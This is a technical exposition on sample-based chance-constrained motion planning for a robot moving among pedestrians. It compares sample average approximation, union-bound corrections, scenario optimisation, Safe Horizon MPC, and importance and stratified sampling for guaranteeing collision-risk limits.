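In the formula, the mark of sample i depends on g(x, δᵢ). If x is fixed, the marks are independent because the samples are. But if the optimiser computed x from δ₁, …, δ_N, every mark depends on all the samples, and the count no longer follows a binomial distribution. Brudermüller and colleagues point out that their rule gives the probability of rejecting a given bad plan, and that the probability of rejecting all bad plans is generally lower.

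Real candidates overlap much more than those in the table. If all 400 were slight variations of one route, they would collide in nearly the same samples, so they would pass or fail together and the error rate would stay close to 1.5%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how differently the candidates perform on the samples, not just on how many there are.

A shipping problem in Luedtke and Ahmed's *A Sample Approximation Approach for Optimization with Probabilistic Constraints* shows how far the true risk can exceed the estimate when the plan is chosen on the same samples. The task was to choose 2,000 shipment amounts, from 40 suppliers to 50 customers, so that all the random demands were met with a probability of at least 95%. With 5,000 samples, of which 3% were allowed to violate the constraint, the solutions of ten runs had an average true risk of about 4.9%. For a solution fixed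 before sampling, with that same risk, the standard error of the estimate is 0.3 percentage points, so the gap between 3% and 4.9% is about six standard errors. Doubling the sample to 10,000 reduced the average true risk to 4.2%.

A robot trajectory with only a few parameters can overfit its samples much less than a plan with 2,000 shipment amounts can, so its bias should be smaller, but the bias does not vanish at the sample sizes used in robotics. Brudermüller and colleagues criticise plain sample average methods, including the one in *Sample Average Approximation Method for Chance Constrained Programming* (Pagnoncelli, Ahmed and Shapiro, 2009), as overly optimistic when samples are few.

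### Counting the candidates

Boole's inequality gives the simplest correction. If the designer fixes M candidate plans before drawing the samples, the probability that at least one bad plan passes is at most M times the probability for a single plan:

P(some bad plan passes) ≤ M · C(k; N, η)

A union bound over the M candidate plans corrects for choosing the plan on the same samples. To keep the bound below β, the designer uses the same allowed-count rule as for a fixed plan, with β/M in place of β. The bound holds however much the candidates overlap.

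If the test allows no collisions, the bound becomes M(1 − η)ᴺ ≤ β, and therefore

N ≥ ln(M/β) / −ln(1 − η)

For 400 candidates, η = 0.05 and β = 0.05, this requires 176 samples, compared with 59 for one fixed plan. A million candidates require 328. Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates adds only about 45 samples, because M appears inside a logarithm. The footpath robot's 100 samples are still too few, since they cover at most eight candidates.

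Allowing some collisions makes the test less strict but needs more samples. Luedtke and Ahmed derive a sample size for this case from Hoeffding's inequality:

N ≥ ln(M/β) / ( 2(η − k/N)² )

With 400 candidates and an allowed fraction k/N of 0.025, this gives about 7,190 samples. Most of that number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is as loose here as for a fixed plan. The exact binomial sum with β/400 allows 22 collisions in 900 samples, or 2.4%, which is nearly the same fraction with an eighth of the samples.

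The union bound covers every plan that passes, not just the optimal one, so the optimiser may stop early or use any heuristic to choose among the passing plans. Luedtke and Ahmed count this as an advantage over scenario bounds, which cover only the optimal solution.

M is easy to count for a library of manoeuvres, such as 20 speed profiles on each of 20 paths, but it can easily be miscounted for an adaptive search. CC-VPSTO, the planner of Brudermüller and colleagues, generates a batch of trajectories, counts their collisions, and generates the next batch near the better ones. All batches use the same samples, so the later candidates depend on the earlier counts. M must then include every plan the search could have reached under any draw of the samples, not only the few hundred it evaluated.

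Even so, M can be manageable. Say ten numbers describe a trajectory, for example the coordinates of five points along it. With 100 possible values for each number, there are 10²⁰ plans, and a test that allows no collisions needs 957 samples to cover them all. If the computer stores each number in 32 bits, there are 2³²⁰ plans, and the test needs 4,383 samples.

However, to pass such a test the robot would have to be very cautious and keep well away from everybody. Even a fixed plan with a collision risk of 0.1%, a fiftieth of the limit, has only a 38% chance of getting through 957 samples without a collision.

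### Bounds for a continuous set of plans

If the plan can vary continuously, M is infinite and the union bound doesn't apply directly. Luedtke and Ahmed therefore assume that the constraint function g is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that in every possible future, g changes by at most L times the change in the plan. Distance has this property, because if every point of the robot's path moves by at most 1 centimetre, the robot's distance from a pedestrian changes by at most 1 centimetre.

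Their proof replaces the infinite set with a finite one:

1. Choose a small margin γ, and enough representative plans that every plan has a close neighbour among them. For any plan and its representative, g must differ by at most γ in every future, and the true risks must be nearly equal.
2. Treat a sample as collision-free only if the robot clears the pedestrian by at least γ more than the collision distance. The representative then doesn't collide in that sample either.
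3. A bad plan can therefore pass only if its representative passes an ordinary test, and the representative is nearly as risky. The union bound over the representatives limits the probability of this.

For a test that allows no violations, the resulting sample size is

N ≥ (2/η) · [ ln(1/β) + n · ln(2LD/γ) + ln(2/η) ]

where n is the number of variables that describe the plan and D is the largest distance by which any one of them can vary. With ten variables, D = 4 metres, L = 2 and a margin of 5 centimetres, this is 2,575 samples. Reducing the margin to 5 millimetres adds only about 920 more. But if the test is to allow violations in 2.5% of the samples, the corresponding formula asks for about 208,000.

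Luedtke and Ahmed did not use these sample sizes in their experiments because the optimisation problems would have been too large to solve. They expect much smaller samples to be enough in practice, and they recommend checking the solution afterwards.

Statistical learning theory has other ways to measure how well a set of plans can adapt to the samples. One is the VC dimension, the largest number of samples for which the set contains a plan for every possible pattern of collisions and misses. Another is the Rademacher complexity. To compute it, give each sample a random sign, +1 or −1, and find the plan whose marks agree best with the signs. The average agreement over many random assignments is the complexity R. A set of plans that can match pure noise can also match the accidents of a particular draw, so a larger R calls for a larger correction. With confidence 1 − β, every plan in the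 set satisfies

P( g(x, δ) > 0 ) ≤ p̂(x) + 2R + √( ln(1/β) / (2N) )

R is often hard to calculate. Brudermüller and colleagues found an upper bound on it, by way of the VC dimension, for round robots and round obstacles. In the plane, with one obstacle and a single time step, the allowed count becomes

k = ηN − √( 6N · ln(eN/3) ) − √( N · ln(1/β) / 2 )

For N = 1,000, η = 0.05 and β = 0.05, the three terms are 50, 202 and 39, so k = −191 and no plan can pass, even one with no collisions. With 1,000 samples, the bound is usable only for risk limits above 24%. A limit of 5% needs about 33,000 samples.

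More obstacles or time steps greatly increase the number of samples required, because the bound multiplies the middle term by the number of obstacles and the number of steps. For one pedestrian over 40 steps, no plan can pass with fewer than about 70 million samples. Selection bias alone can't account for so many, because for trajectories described by ten 32-bit numbers, a union bound with Hoeffding's inequality needs about 45,000 samples, however many steps the robot checks. Brudermüller and colleagues use their Rademacher bound only as a baseline and describe it as conservative and limited to one kind of problem.

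For some constraints, a bound that covers all plans needs hardly more samples than a test of one plan. Vinod and Di Cairano (2023), in *Sample quantile-based programming for non-convex separable chance constraints*, consider constraint functions that are the sum of two terms, one depending only on the plan and the other only on the random future. An example is an obstacle that moves along a known path but has an uncertain radius. The radius is the only random number that affects whether the robot hits the obstacle, and plans differ only in the largest radius at which they avoid a collision. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of a sampled distribution at all such thresholds at once. A 5% limit on the probability of violating one constraint then requires 600 samples at 95% confidence, regardless of how many variables describe the plan. Hoeffding's inequality requires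 the same number for a fixed plan.

In a motion-planning test with a required avoidance probability of 95%, Vinod and Di Cairano found a plan with an objective value of 122, where the true minimum was 117. The plan's lowest avoidance probability was 97.7%. Their method does not fit the pedestrian on the footpath, because which futures endanger the robot depends on whether it passes in front of the pedestrian or behind.

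### Testing the chosen plan on fresh samples

All of these bounds protect against every bad plan in the set, although the robot will execute only one. Letting the optimiser search with any number of samples, however small, and then testing its final plan on new samples from the same prediction model is usually more efficient. The final plan does not depend on the new samples, so the exact binomial guarantee holds again. The test requires no union bound, Lipschitz constant or knowledge of how the optimiser works. Brudermüller and colleagues prove that such a test rejects a bad plan with probability at least 1 − β.

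Testing the final plan on fresh samples adds little computation, because it checks only one plan. An optimiser that compares 400 candidates on 100 samples performs 40,000 checks, and testing the final plan on 1,000 fresh samples adds 1,000. But drawing the samples may take more computation than checking them. Brudermüller and colleagues report that simulating obstacle movements is the biggest bottleneck in their planner. In the shipping problem, Luedtke and Ahmed tested each solution on 250,000 new samples, which often took longer than finding the solution.

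It helps to make the fresh set larger than the one used for the search, because a larger test rejects fewer good plans at the same confidence.

The search also needs to allow fewer collisions. An optimiser allowed 5 collisions in 100 samples tends to return plans with a true risk of 5% or more. A test on fresh samples at 95% confidence will reject nearly all of these plans, and the robot will have wasted its computing time.

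### Retrying after a rejection

If the plan fails, the planner can optimise again and test the new plan, but each additional test is another chance for a bad plan to pass. If a planner submits bad plans to five independent tests with β = 0.05, the probability that at least one passes can be as high as 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. With ten tests it can reach 40%.

A designer who wants to allow five attempts can run each test at β = 0.01, which keeps the total error within 5%. The smallest test then needs 90 collision-free samples instead of 59, and a test that allows one collision needs 130 samples instead of 93. If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the designer can halve the permitted error each time, starting at 2.5%. The first four tests then need 72, 86, 99 and 113 collision-free samples, and the total error stays below 5% however many attempts are made.

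Five tests at β = 0.01 can share one set of fresh samples, as long as the only feedback to the optimiser is that the previous plan failed. The plan for each attempt is then chosen independently of these samples, so the union bound applies. If the optimiser instead uses information about which samples collided to avoid those collisions, the new plan is fitted to the test samples, and they are no longer fresh.

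Another way to use the same error allowance is to test the five best plans from the search, all on the same 90 or 130 fresh samples, and execute the fastest one that passes. The computing time is more predictable than with repeated optimisation.

Every scheme must handle the case where no candidate plan passes. Brudermüller and colleagues advise limiting the number of candidates or the computing time, and having a fallback strategy or recovery controller ready. The rest of the previous cycle's plan is a natural fallback because the planner chose it before drawing the current samples. It therefore counts as fixed, and the ordinary binomial test applies to it.

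### How the uncorrected count performed

CC-VPSTO applies the reduced binomial count inside the optimiser, on the same samples that guide the search, and does not test its plans on fresh samples while the robot is moving. Brudermüller and colleagues call this a heuristic. Besides their results for a given plan and for fresh samples, they prove a guarantee only under the strong assumption that, in all but a fraction ε of futures, either every plan in the search set collides or none does. The chosen plan's risk is then at most η + ε with confidence 1 − β.

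This assumption is reasonable if the optimiser only makes small adjustments to a previous plan, which is why the paper uses it for replanning. The paper acknowledges that the assumption may not hold at every step and can't be verified directly. If the optimiser considers passing either in front of a pedestrian or behind, a large share of the dangerous futures endanger only one of the two routes, and ε is then too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

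The authors therefore measured how often the heuristic fails. In their main offline test, a round robot had to plan one complete trajectory past a stationary obstacle whose position followed a Gaussian distribution. They ran the planner 100,000 times for every combination of risk limit and sample size, with new samples each time, and estimated the true risk of each resulting plan on 10,000 further samples. They wanted at most 5% of plans to exceed the risk limit. The table shows results for the three most relevant risk limits, all at most 20%. Its last column is the binomial probability that a fixed plan whose true risk equals the limit passes.

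| Risk limit η | N | Allowed count k | Average risk of the chosen plans | Plans over the limit | A fixed plan at the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 1 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 4% |
| 5% | 1,000 | 38 | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4% |
| 10% | 100 | 4 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 84 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 5% |
| 20% | 100 | 13 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 1,000 | 178 | 17.9% | 5.7% | 4% |

The failure rate was above 5% in most settings, but the highest was only 7.5%, at a risk limit of 60% and N = 100. The selection bias shows in the average risks. With N = 100 and η = 0.05, at most 1% of the samples were allowed to collide, yet the chosen plans had an average true risk of 2.2%. With 1,000 samples, the gap was only 0.1 percentage points.

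A simpler problem helps explain why the heuristic came so close to its target. Suppose the planner chooses only how closely to pass the obstacle, and a closer pass collides in every sample in which a wider pass does. One pass has a true risk of exactly η. It depends on the distribution and not on the samples drawn, so it is a fixed plan. Any riskier plan passes closer and collides in at least as many samples. The planner can therefore accept a plan with risk above η only if the plan with risk η has k collisions or fewer, which happens with probability C(k; N, η), at most β. The search needs no correction in this case, even if it compares infinitely many distances.

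The offline test had nearly this form, with one obstacle and passing distance as the main choice. However, the optimiser found two different locally best routes and could also vary their shape, which probably accounts for much of the excess over the last column. Measurement error also contributed. For a plan with a risk near 5%, an estimate from 10,000 samples has a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, enough to make some acceptable plans appear to exceed the limit.

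Brudermüller and colleagues also tested an obstacle whose position had a distribution with three peaks, using 200 samples and 1,000 runs for each risk limit. Fewer than 3% of the plans exceeded the limit when it was 5% or 10%, but 6.9% did when it was 20%, which is nearly three standard errors above the target failure rate of 5%. They conclude that distributions with several peaks require more samples. The failure rates are weak evidence for that, because the planner had failed almost as often (6.6% of the time) with a single peak and half as many samples.

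Several peaks, or several pedestrians, may matter for a different reason, which is that they can open up additional routes that collide in different samples. The search is then closer to choosing among the unrelated candidates in the table than to choosing a single passing distance. If, within each route, closer passes collide in every sample where wider ones do, a union bound over the routes is enough, and the number of plans on each route doesn't matter. A test that allows one collision at a 5% limit then needs 93 samples for one route, 110 for two and 146 for ten.

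## Requiring the plan to avoid every sampled trajectory

Scenario optimisation allows no violations at all. The planner draws N trajectory samples and looks for the cheapest plan that stays clear of the obstacles in every one of them:

minimise J(x) subject to g(x, δᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N

Fifty-nine collision-free samples are enough for a fixed plan, but an optimised plan needs more. Scenario theory gives the required number. Its guarantee applies to the optimised plan itself, without a union bound over candidates or a second set of samples.

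### The convex case

The theory is simplest for convex problems. Here that means that the cost J is convex and that, in every future, any blend of two permitted plans is also permitted. Suppose d numbers describe a plan. Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the optimised plan x* then satisfies

P( risk of x* > η ) ≤ C(d − 1; N, η)

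where C is the same binomial sum as before. Optimising d variables therefore takes as many samples as testing a fixed plan with d − 1 collisions allowed.

Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The Scenario Approach for Systems and Control Design*, give a simpler condition that is sufficient but asks for more samples than necessary:

N ≥ (2/η) · ( ln(1/β) + d )

For d = 20 and η = β = 0.05, this is 40 × (3.0 + 20), or 920 samples. Using the binomial sum reduces this to 554.

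| Decision variables d | N from the binomial sum | N from the simple formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 160 |
| 2 | 93 | 200 |
| 5 | 181 | 320 |
| 10 | 311 | 520 |
| 20 | 554 | 920 |
| 80 | about 1,900 | 3,320 |

The last row is for a robot that chooses a speed and a steering rate at each of 40 steps. Describing the trajectory with fewer numbers, such as a few points along it, reduces N considerably.

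Lowering β from 0.05 to one in ten billion increases the number of samples required only from 920 to 1,722. Campi and colleagues recommend values this small so that the designer can, in practice, ignore the chance of an unlucky draw.

### Support constraints

The number of variables matters because it limits how many samples can influence the solution. A support constraint is a sample whose removal would change the optimal plan. Campi and Garatti illustrate this with the smallest circle that contains a set of random points. Two or three points on its edge determine the circle, and deleting any other point does not change it. The circle has three variables, two for the centre and one for the radius, and a convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints.

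To bound the risk, we can draw N + 1 samples, set one aside at random, and optimise the plan on the other N. If the plan collides in the held-out sample, putting that sample back would change the plan, so the sample is a support constraint of the full set. The average risk of the optimised plan is therefore at most the average number of support constraints divided by N + 1. With 20 variables and 554 samples, that is at most 20/555, or 3.6%.

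The confidence bound needs a further step. Take any group of d samples and the plan they determine. If that plan has a risk above η, the other N − d samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − η)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. There are (N choose d) such groups, so a union bound gives

P( risk of x* > η ) ≤ (N choose d) · (1 − η)ᴺ⁻ᵈ

This older bound on a probability can exceed one, which makes it useless. For a circle around 1,650 points and a limit of 1%, it gives 48.4. The newer proof starts with problems that always have exactly d support constraints. Exactly one group then determines the solution in each draw, so the groups' probabilities must add up to one. Campi and Garatti use this fact to obtain the binomial sum, which is about 0.00001 for the circle.

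The binomial sum is exact for problems with d support constraints in every draw, so improving it requires more information about the problem. When there are fewer support constraints, the bound is conservative. Grammatico (2016) derives tighter upper bounds on the number of support constraints for problems with certain structures, which reduces the required sample size.

### Sampling and discarding

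Avoiding every sample usually keeps the risk well below the limit. Campi and Garatti, in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization*, show this with a one-variable problem and a risk limit of 20%. With 15 samples and no violations, the solution breaks the limit in 3.5% of draws, but its average risk is only about 6%. With 552 samples, of which the optimiser may discard 93, the failure rate is the same but the average risk is 17%, much closer to the limit.

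Their theorem covers convex problems in which the planner discards k of the N samples and optimises on the rest. The confidence is at least 1 − β if

(k + d − 1 choose k) · C(k + d − 1; N, η) ≤ β

The planner may discard samples by any rule, including a greedy one that repeatedly drops the sample whose removal lowers the objective most. The only condition is that the final plan violates the constraints for every discarded sample. The factor in front of the binomial sum accounts for the freedom to choose which samples to drop.

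If the planner always finds the best k samples to discard, it solves the same problem as SAA with k allowed violations, but the two methods set k differently. For d = 20, η = β = 0.05 and N = 1,000, plain SAA allows 50 violations and the binomial rule for a fixed plan allows 38. Sampling and discarding allows only 3, because it also accounts for the selection bias. With 10,000 samples, it allows about 250, compared with about 460 for a fixed plan. As N grows further, the allowed fraction approaches η.

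Part of this gap may come from the proof. Campi and Garatti show that a rule valid for every convex problem and every way of discarding must at least satisfy the condition without the factor in front. That weaker condition would allow 19 violations in 1,000 samples, so the best possible rule allows between 3 and 19.

Discarding samples also lets a designer see how much the solution improves as the risk increases. In one example, Campi and Garatti fitted a curved strip around 2,000 data points. Dropping 90 points narrowed the strip from 6.08 to 2.06 but raised the bound on the probability that a new point falls outside it from 1.7% to 9.7%.

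### Why obstacles break convexity

A robot can pass a pedestrian on the left or the right, but the average of the two plans goes through the pedestrian. The set of collision-free plans is therefore not convex, and d no longer limits the number of support constraints.

Even a problem with one decision variable can have many support constraints. Suppose the robot chooses only when to start crossing, and the goal is to start as early as possible. One sampled walk blocks starting times from 0 to 1.1 seconds, another from 1 to 2.1, and a third from 2 to 3. The robot has to wait 3 seconds. Removing any one of the three walks would let it start earlier, so all three are support constraints even though d = 1.

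Campi, Garatti and Ramponi (2018) extended the theory to such problems by reversing the order of work. The planner first solves the problem, then counts the samples n that were enough to determine the solution, and only then calculates a risk bound:

η(n) = 1 − ( β / ( N · (N choose n) ) )^( 1/(N − n) )

This is the older union bound again, with β split equally among the N possible values of n. For N = 1,351 and 99% confidence, it gives:

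| Samples n that determine the plan | Bound on the plan's risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.9% |
| 5 | 3.1% |
| 10 | 5.0% |
| 15 | 6.7% |

Many more samples are needed without convexity. A convex problem with ten variables would need only about 370 samples for a limit of 5% at the same confidence.

Another approach restricts the search to plans that all carry a guarantee, so the guarantee holds even if the solver finds only a local optimum. In *Randomized Nonlinear MPC for Uncertain Control-Affine Systems with Bounded Closed-Loop Constraint Violations*, Zhang, Grammatico and colleagues first solve several small convex scenario problems, then choose the next control only from blends of their solutions. In a simulation of a unicycle following a circle, this took 29 samples, while a bound from statistical learning theory required 285. The method does not directly apply to avoiding a pedestrian,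 because the free space around a pedestrian is not convex, unlike the disc the unicycle had to stay inside.

### Safe Horizon MPC

De Groot and colleagues built a real-time planner, Safe Horizon MPC, on the nonconvex theory and published it in the *International Journal of Robotics Research* in 2025. The planner counts support constraints while it optimises. Counting them by removing each sample in turn and solving the problem again would take about N + 1 times as long as solving it once.

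Before the robot starts, the designer chooses η, β and a support limit, the largest number of support constraints the planner will accept. The main simulations used 0.05, 0.01 and 10, which gives N = 1,351. Each control cycle then runs as follows.

1. The planner draws 1,351 trajectory samples. Each contains the movements of all pedestrians over 20 steps of 0.2 seconds.
2. For each sampled position, it draws a straight line between the pedestrian and the robot's position in the previous plan. The new plan has to stay on the robot's side. The forbidden side contains the whole collision disc, so this can only make the plan more cautious.
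3. At each step, it keeps only the lines that border the remaining free space, which form a polygon around the robot's previous position.
4. The solver improves the trajectory in up to 12 rounds, each of which is a convex problem. After each round, the planner records every sample whose line the trajectory touches.
5. If the total number of recorded samples is at most 10 and the plan satisfies all constraints, the robot executes the first control. Otherwise it slows down.

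The count in step 4 works because each round is convex. A sample that the trajectory never touches could be removed from every round without changing the result. The count may include samples that affected only an intermediate round, so it can be too high but not too low.

Some draws contain a pedestrian so close to the robot that no plan avoids every sample. The solver may still return a plan by shrinking the required distance, but that plan is not certified. For any one cycle, the guarantee is that the planner certifies a plan with a risk above 5% in at most 1% of draws. The robot slows down instead of following an uncertified plan, and the guarantee does not cover this slowdown.

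De Groot and colleagues tested the planner in 100 simulated runs among eight pedestrians whose movements followed a known Gaussian model. They measured each plan's joint risk with 100,000 new samples. They compared the planner with others, including CC-MPC, which uses the Gaussian formula for each step and pedestrian, and S-MPCC, which uses scenario optimisation for each step separately.

| Planner and its risk limit | Highest joint risk of any plan | Average time to finish |
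|---|---|---|
| Deterministic forecast, no limit | 99.9% | 10.1 s |
| CC-MPC, 5% per step and pedestrian | 22.6% | 10.3 s |
| CC-MPC, 0.25% per step and pedestrian | 1.6% | 16.9 s |
| S-MPCC, 5% per step | 0.5% | 15.6 s |
| CC-MPC, 0.03% per step and pedestrian | 0.2% | 18.4 s |
| S-MPCC, 0.25% per step | 0.02% | 19.2 s |
| Safe Horizon MPC, 5% for the whole plan | 0.9% | 16.0 s |

Only the planners in the last three rows are designed to keep the joint risk within 5%. Safe Horizon MPC was the fastest of these by 2.4 seconds. The deterministic planner collided 102 times in total, and the others never did. But S-MPCC with 5% per step was slightly faster than Safe Horizon MPC and had a lower measured risk, even though its limit guarantees much less. The experiment supports Safe Horizon MPC for a designer who needs a guarantee on the joint risk, but it doesn't show that the guarantee was necessary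 for good driving.

The advantage was clearer when pedestrians could also turn and cross the robot's path. Safe Horizon MPC took 16.3 seconds on average to finish, compared with 17.6 for S-MPCC with 5% per step, and 18.8 and 19.6 for the two planners with comparable guarantees. The highest joint risk of a Safe Horizon plan was 1.1%.

In both simulations, the planner used less than a quarter of its 5% risk allowance. The support limit explains some of this gap, since the support count reached 10 in only 2 of 33,564 planning cycles in the Gaussian simulation, but most of it comes from the bound. By the argument with one sample set aside, plans that depend on at most 10 of about 1,351 samples have an average risk of at most 0.74%. Garatti and Campi's *On the consistency of the risk evaluation in the scenario approach* (2021) likewise derives risk intervals centred on the solution's complexity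 (essentially its number of support constraints) divided by N. The 5% bound is much higher because it has to hold in 99% of draws for any nonconvex problem.

De Groot and colleagues also ran the planner on a small wheeled robot among up to three people, with a support limit of 6. With three people, the support count exceeded the limit 30 times, and the robot slowed down. There were no collisions. In their 2023 version of the study, however, Safe Horizon MPC collided three times in simulations with pedestrians who might turn. When a pedestrian turned, the prediction changed between cycles, which left the planner without a feasible plan, and the robot froze in place.

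That version also discarded samples, which the 2025 planner does not do. In the nonconvex theory, every discarded sample counts as a support constraint, and removing it can cause another sample to constrain the plan too. In a small example with a 10% risk limit, discarding 20 samples raised the required N from 290 to 1,250. Discarding also brought the risk closer to the limit and made the cost vary less between draws.

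### Choosing between scenarios and counting

Suppose there is a 1% chance that a pedestrian turns back into the robot's path. The pedestrian will turn back in about 14 of 1,351 samples, and a scenario planner has to avoid the pedestrian in all of them. An SAA planner with 1,000 samples and 38 allowed violations can ignore the 10 or so samples in which the pedestrian turns back and still have about 28 violations left. A 5% risk limit permits this, so a designer who finds it unacceptable needs a lower limit.

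A larger sample also makes a scenario plan more cautious, because the robot must avoid more extreme walks, but it lets an SAA plan with a corrected count come closer to the limit.

Scenario optimisation suits a robot that needs a guarantee for each optimised plan and has room to keep its distance, provided that few samples determine its plans. It also gives the solver ordinary constraints instead of a count that changes in whole-number steps. De Groot and colleagues describe the planner of Brudermüller and colleagues as less conservative than their own but about ten times slower. At low risk limits, scenario optimisation takes a lot of computation because it needs many samples. With η = 0.005 and a support limit of 10, Safe Horizon MPC would need about 19,600.

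SAA is the better choice where excessive caution would stop the robot from making progress, such as in a dense crowd. A designer who also needs a guarantee for the optimised plan has to test it on fresh samples.

The same test can reduce the number of samples scenario optimisation needs. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* describes optimising on fewer samples at the risk of needing several attempts. For example, if plans typically depend on four samples, optimising on 200 gives an average risk of at most about 2%. Testing a plan on 660 fresh samples and allowing up to 20 collisions verifies a 5% risk limit with 99% confidence, and a plan with a 2% risk passes about 97% of the time. An attempt takes 860 samples instead of 1,351 and doesn't require counting support constraints. Some plans will be riskier than average and fail the test more often.

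## Rare obstacle movements missing from the sample

A planner that works from samples can respond only to movements that occur in them. Suppose the prediction model gives the pedestrian on the footpath a 1% chance of swerving into the robot's path. A single trajectory sample lacks the swerve with probability 0.99, so all 100 samples lack it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. For a movement of probability q and a sample of size N, the chance is

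(1 − q)ᴺ

| Probability of the movement | Missing from 100 samples | Missing from 1,000 | Missing from 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If no sample contains the swerve, a plan that passes 1 metre from the pedestrian and a plan that passes 3 metres away can both have a count of zero. The optimiser then chooses between them on travel time alone, and the closer plan is usually faster. The count also doesn't show which way to adjust the plan, because the count stays at zero after small changes.

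Drawing new samples in later cycles helps a little. A robot that replans ten times a second will sample a swerve with a 1% chance of occurring in about six of every ten cycles, and one with a 0.1% chance in about one. It may therefore leave more room for the obstacle in one cycle and less in the next.

### When a missing movement matters

If 1% of walks include a swerve, 80% of swerves would hit the robot, and all other walks are safe, the plan's true risk is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.8%. This is below a 5% limit, so missing the swerve doesn't lead to a wrong decision. But if ordinary walks already contribute a risk of 4.5%, the swerve raises the total to 5.3%, which puts the plan over the limit.

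Many draws contain no swerve, but the binomial test already allows for this when the plan is fixed, because its error rate depends only on the plan's total violation probability. It accepts the plan with a 5.3% risk in at most 5% of draws.

An optimised plan lacks this protection. Suppose ten different rare movements each have a probability of 0.5% and each block a different part of the footpath. Each movement has a 61% chance of being missing from a draw of 100 samples, so on average six of the ten are missing. If the optimiser finds a plan that avoids the four movements in the sample but would collide in the other six, the plan has no collisions in the sample but a true risk of 3%. This is selection bias again, and a test on fresh samples guards against it.

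Under a limit of 0.5%, the swerve alone makes a plan unacceptable. Yet 45% of 100-sample draws contain no collision, and the simple comparison would accept the plan in all of those draws. The zero-violation rule would have required 598 samples.

### Very small risk limits

Some fields need limits far below 0.5%. In *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization*, Choi, Deo and colleagues (2026) cite failure probabilities below 0.01% for critical structures and a similar target for power cuts. A robot with a limit of 0.01% would need almost 30,000 collision-free samples to certify even one fixed plan. In *Hilbert Space Embedding-based Trajectory Optimization for Multi-Modal Uncertain Obstacle Trajectory Prediction*, Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that drawing just 1,024 samples from a learned predictor took 0.2 seconds on a laptop in a scene with five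 vehicles, which is as long as two control cycles of the footpath robot.

Scenario optimisation has the same difficulty, and every sample adds constraints for the solver. Choi and colleagues calculate that a limit of 0.1% requires 7,992 samples for a problem with a single decision variable. Using the exact binomial sum reduces this to 2,995, but the number of samples still grows in proportion to 1/η. In one of their benchmarks, with five variables and a limit of 0.001%, the ordinary scenario method failed on all 100 test instances with 32 GB of memory and an hour per run.

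Their remedy is a stricter constraint on a smaller sample. For example, if a portfolio's losses must stay below 1,000, the optimiser requires them to stay below 1,000/s in every sample, for some s above 1. The number of samples needed then depends on a risk limit of η^(1/s^α) instead of η, where α describes how fast the tail of the distribution falls (2 for a Gaussian). With η = 0.001% and s^α = 1.2, the effective limit is 0.0068%, so about one-seventh as many samples are needed. The scaled method solved every instance of the benchmark, but its solutions were slightly more cautious.

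The guarantee behind this method holds only as η approaches zero, and it requires a convex problem and a tail of regular shape. When a robot can pass a pedestrian on either side, the problem is not convex. *Risk Control of Traffic Flow Through Chance Constraints and Large Deviation Approximation* (2026) uses large deviation theory, which approximates the probability of a rare event from the most likely way it can happen. This avoids sampling, where each sample would require solving a traffic model again.

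### Importance sampling

Brudermüller and colleagues mention importance sampling as a way to avoid the large samples that low risk limits require. The planner draws from a distribution in which dangerous movements are common, then weights each sample to correct for their overrepresentation. Below, p(δ) is the density of the prediction model and f(δ) is the density of the proposal, the distribution that supplies the samples.

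1. Choose a proposal f under which collisions happen often.
2. Draw N samples δ₁, …, δ_N from f.
3. Give each sample its mark mᵢ as before.
4. Calculate its weight wᵢ = p(δᵢ) / f(δᵢ). A movement that the proposal makes fifty times more common gets a weight of 1/50.
5. Average the weighted marks: p̂(x) = (m₁w₁ + … + m_N w_N) / N.

The average is correct because multiplying and dividing by f leaves the integral for the violation probability unchanged:

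∫ 1{ g(x, δ) > 0 } · p(δ) dδ = ∫ 1{ g(x, δ) > 0 } · ( p(δ) / f(δ) ) · f(δ) dδ

The right-hand side is the expected weighted mark under f. The proposal must give positive density to every possible movement that causes a collision, because the estimate leaves out any movement with zero density under the proposal.

If an obstacle swerves with a probability of 1%, a swerve causes a collision 80% of the time, and all other movements are safe, the true collision risk is 0.8%. In plain sampling, each sample's collision indicator (1 for a collision, 0 otherwise) has a variance of 0.008 × 0.992 = 0.007936. With 100 samples, the standard error of the estimated risk is 0.89 percentage points, which is larger than the true risk.

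Now let the proposal draw a swerve half of the time, without changing how swerves or ordinary walks look. Each swerve has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each ordinary walk a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. Among 100 samples there will be about 50 swerves and 40 collisions, so the estimate is about 40 × 0.02 / 100 = 0.8%, as it should be. A sample contributes 0.02 with probability 0.4 and zero otherwise, so its variance is

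0.4 × 0.02² − 0.008² = 0.000096

This is about 83 times smaller than before. The standard error falls to 0.098 percentage points, and plain sampling would need about 8,300 samples to match it.

*LEADER* (Danesh, Cai and Hsu, 2022) explains that, in theory, the best proposal draws each outcome in proportion to its probability times the size of the quantity being averaged. For collision marks, this means drawing only futures that end in a collision. Every weight then equals the true risk, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing the risk, but a good proposal should resemble it.

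### Stratified sampling and control variates

If the prediction model has separate types of movement, or modes, with known probabilities, the designer can also fix how many samples come from each. This is stratified sampling. With 50 swerves and 50 ordinary walks, the estimate is

p̂(x) = 0.01 × (share of swerves that collide) + 0.99 × (share of ordinary walks that collide)

Stratified sampling is more precise than importance sampling with the same proportions because the number of swerves no longer varies from draw to draw. Even at the natural proportions, with exactly one swerve among 100 samples, it cuts the variance fivefold and ensures that a swerve is always included.

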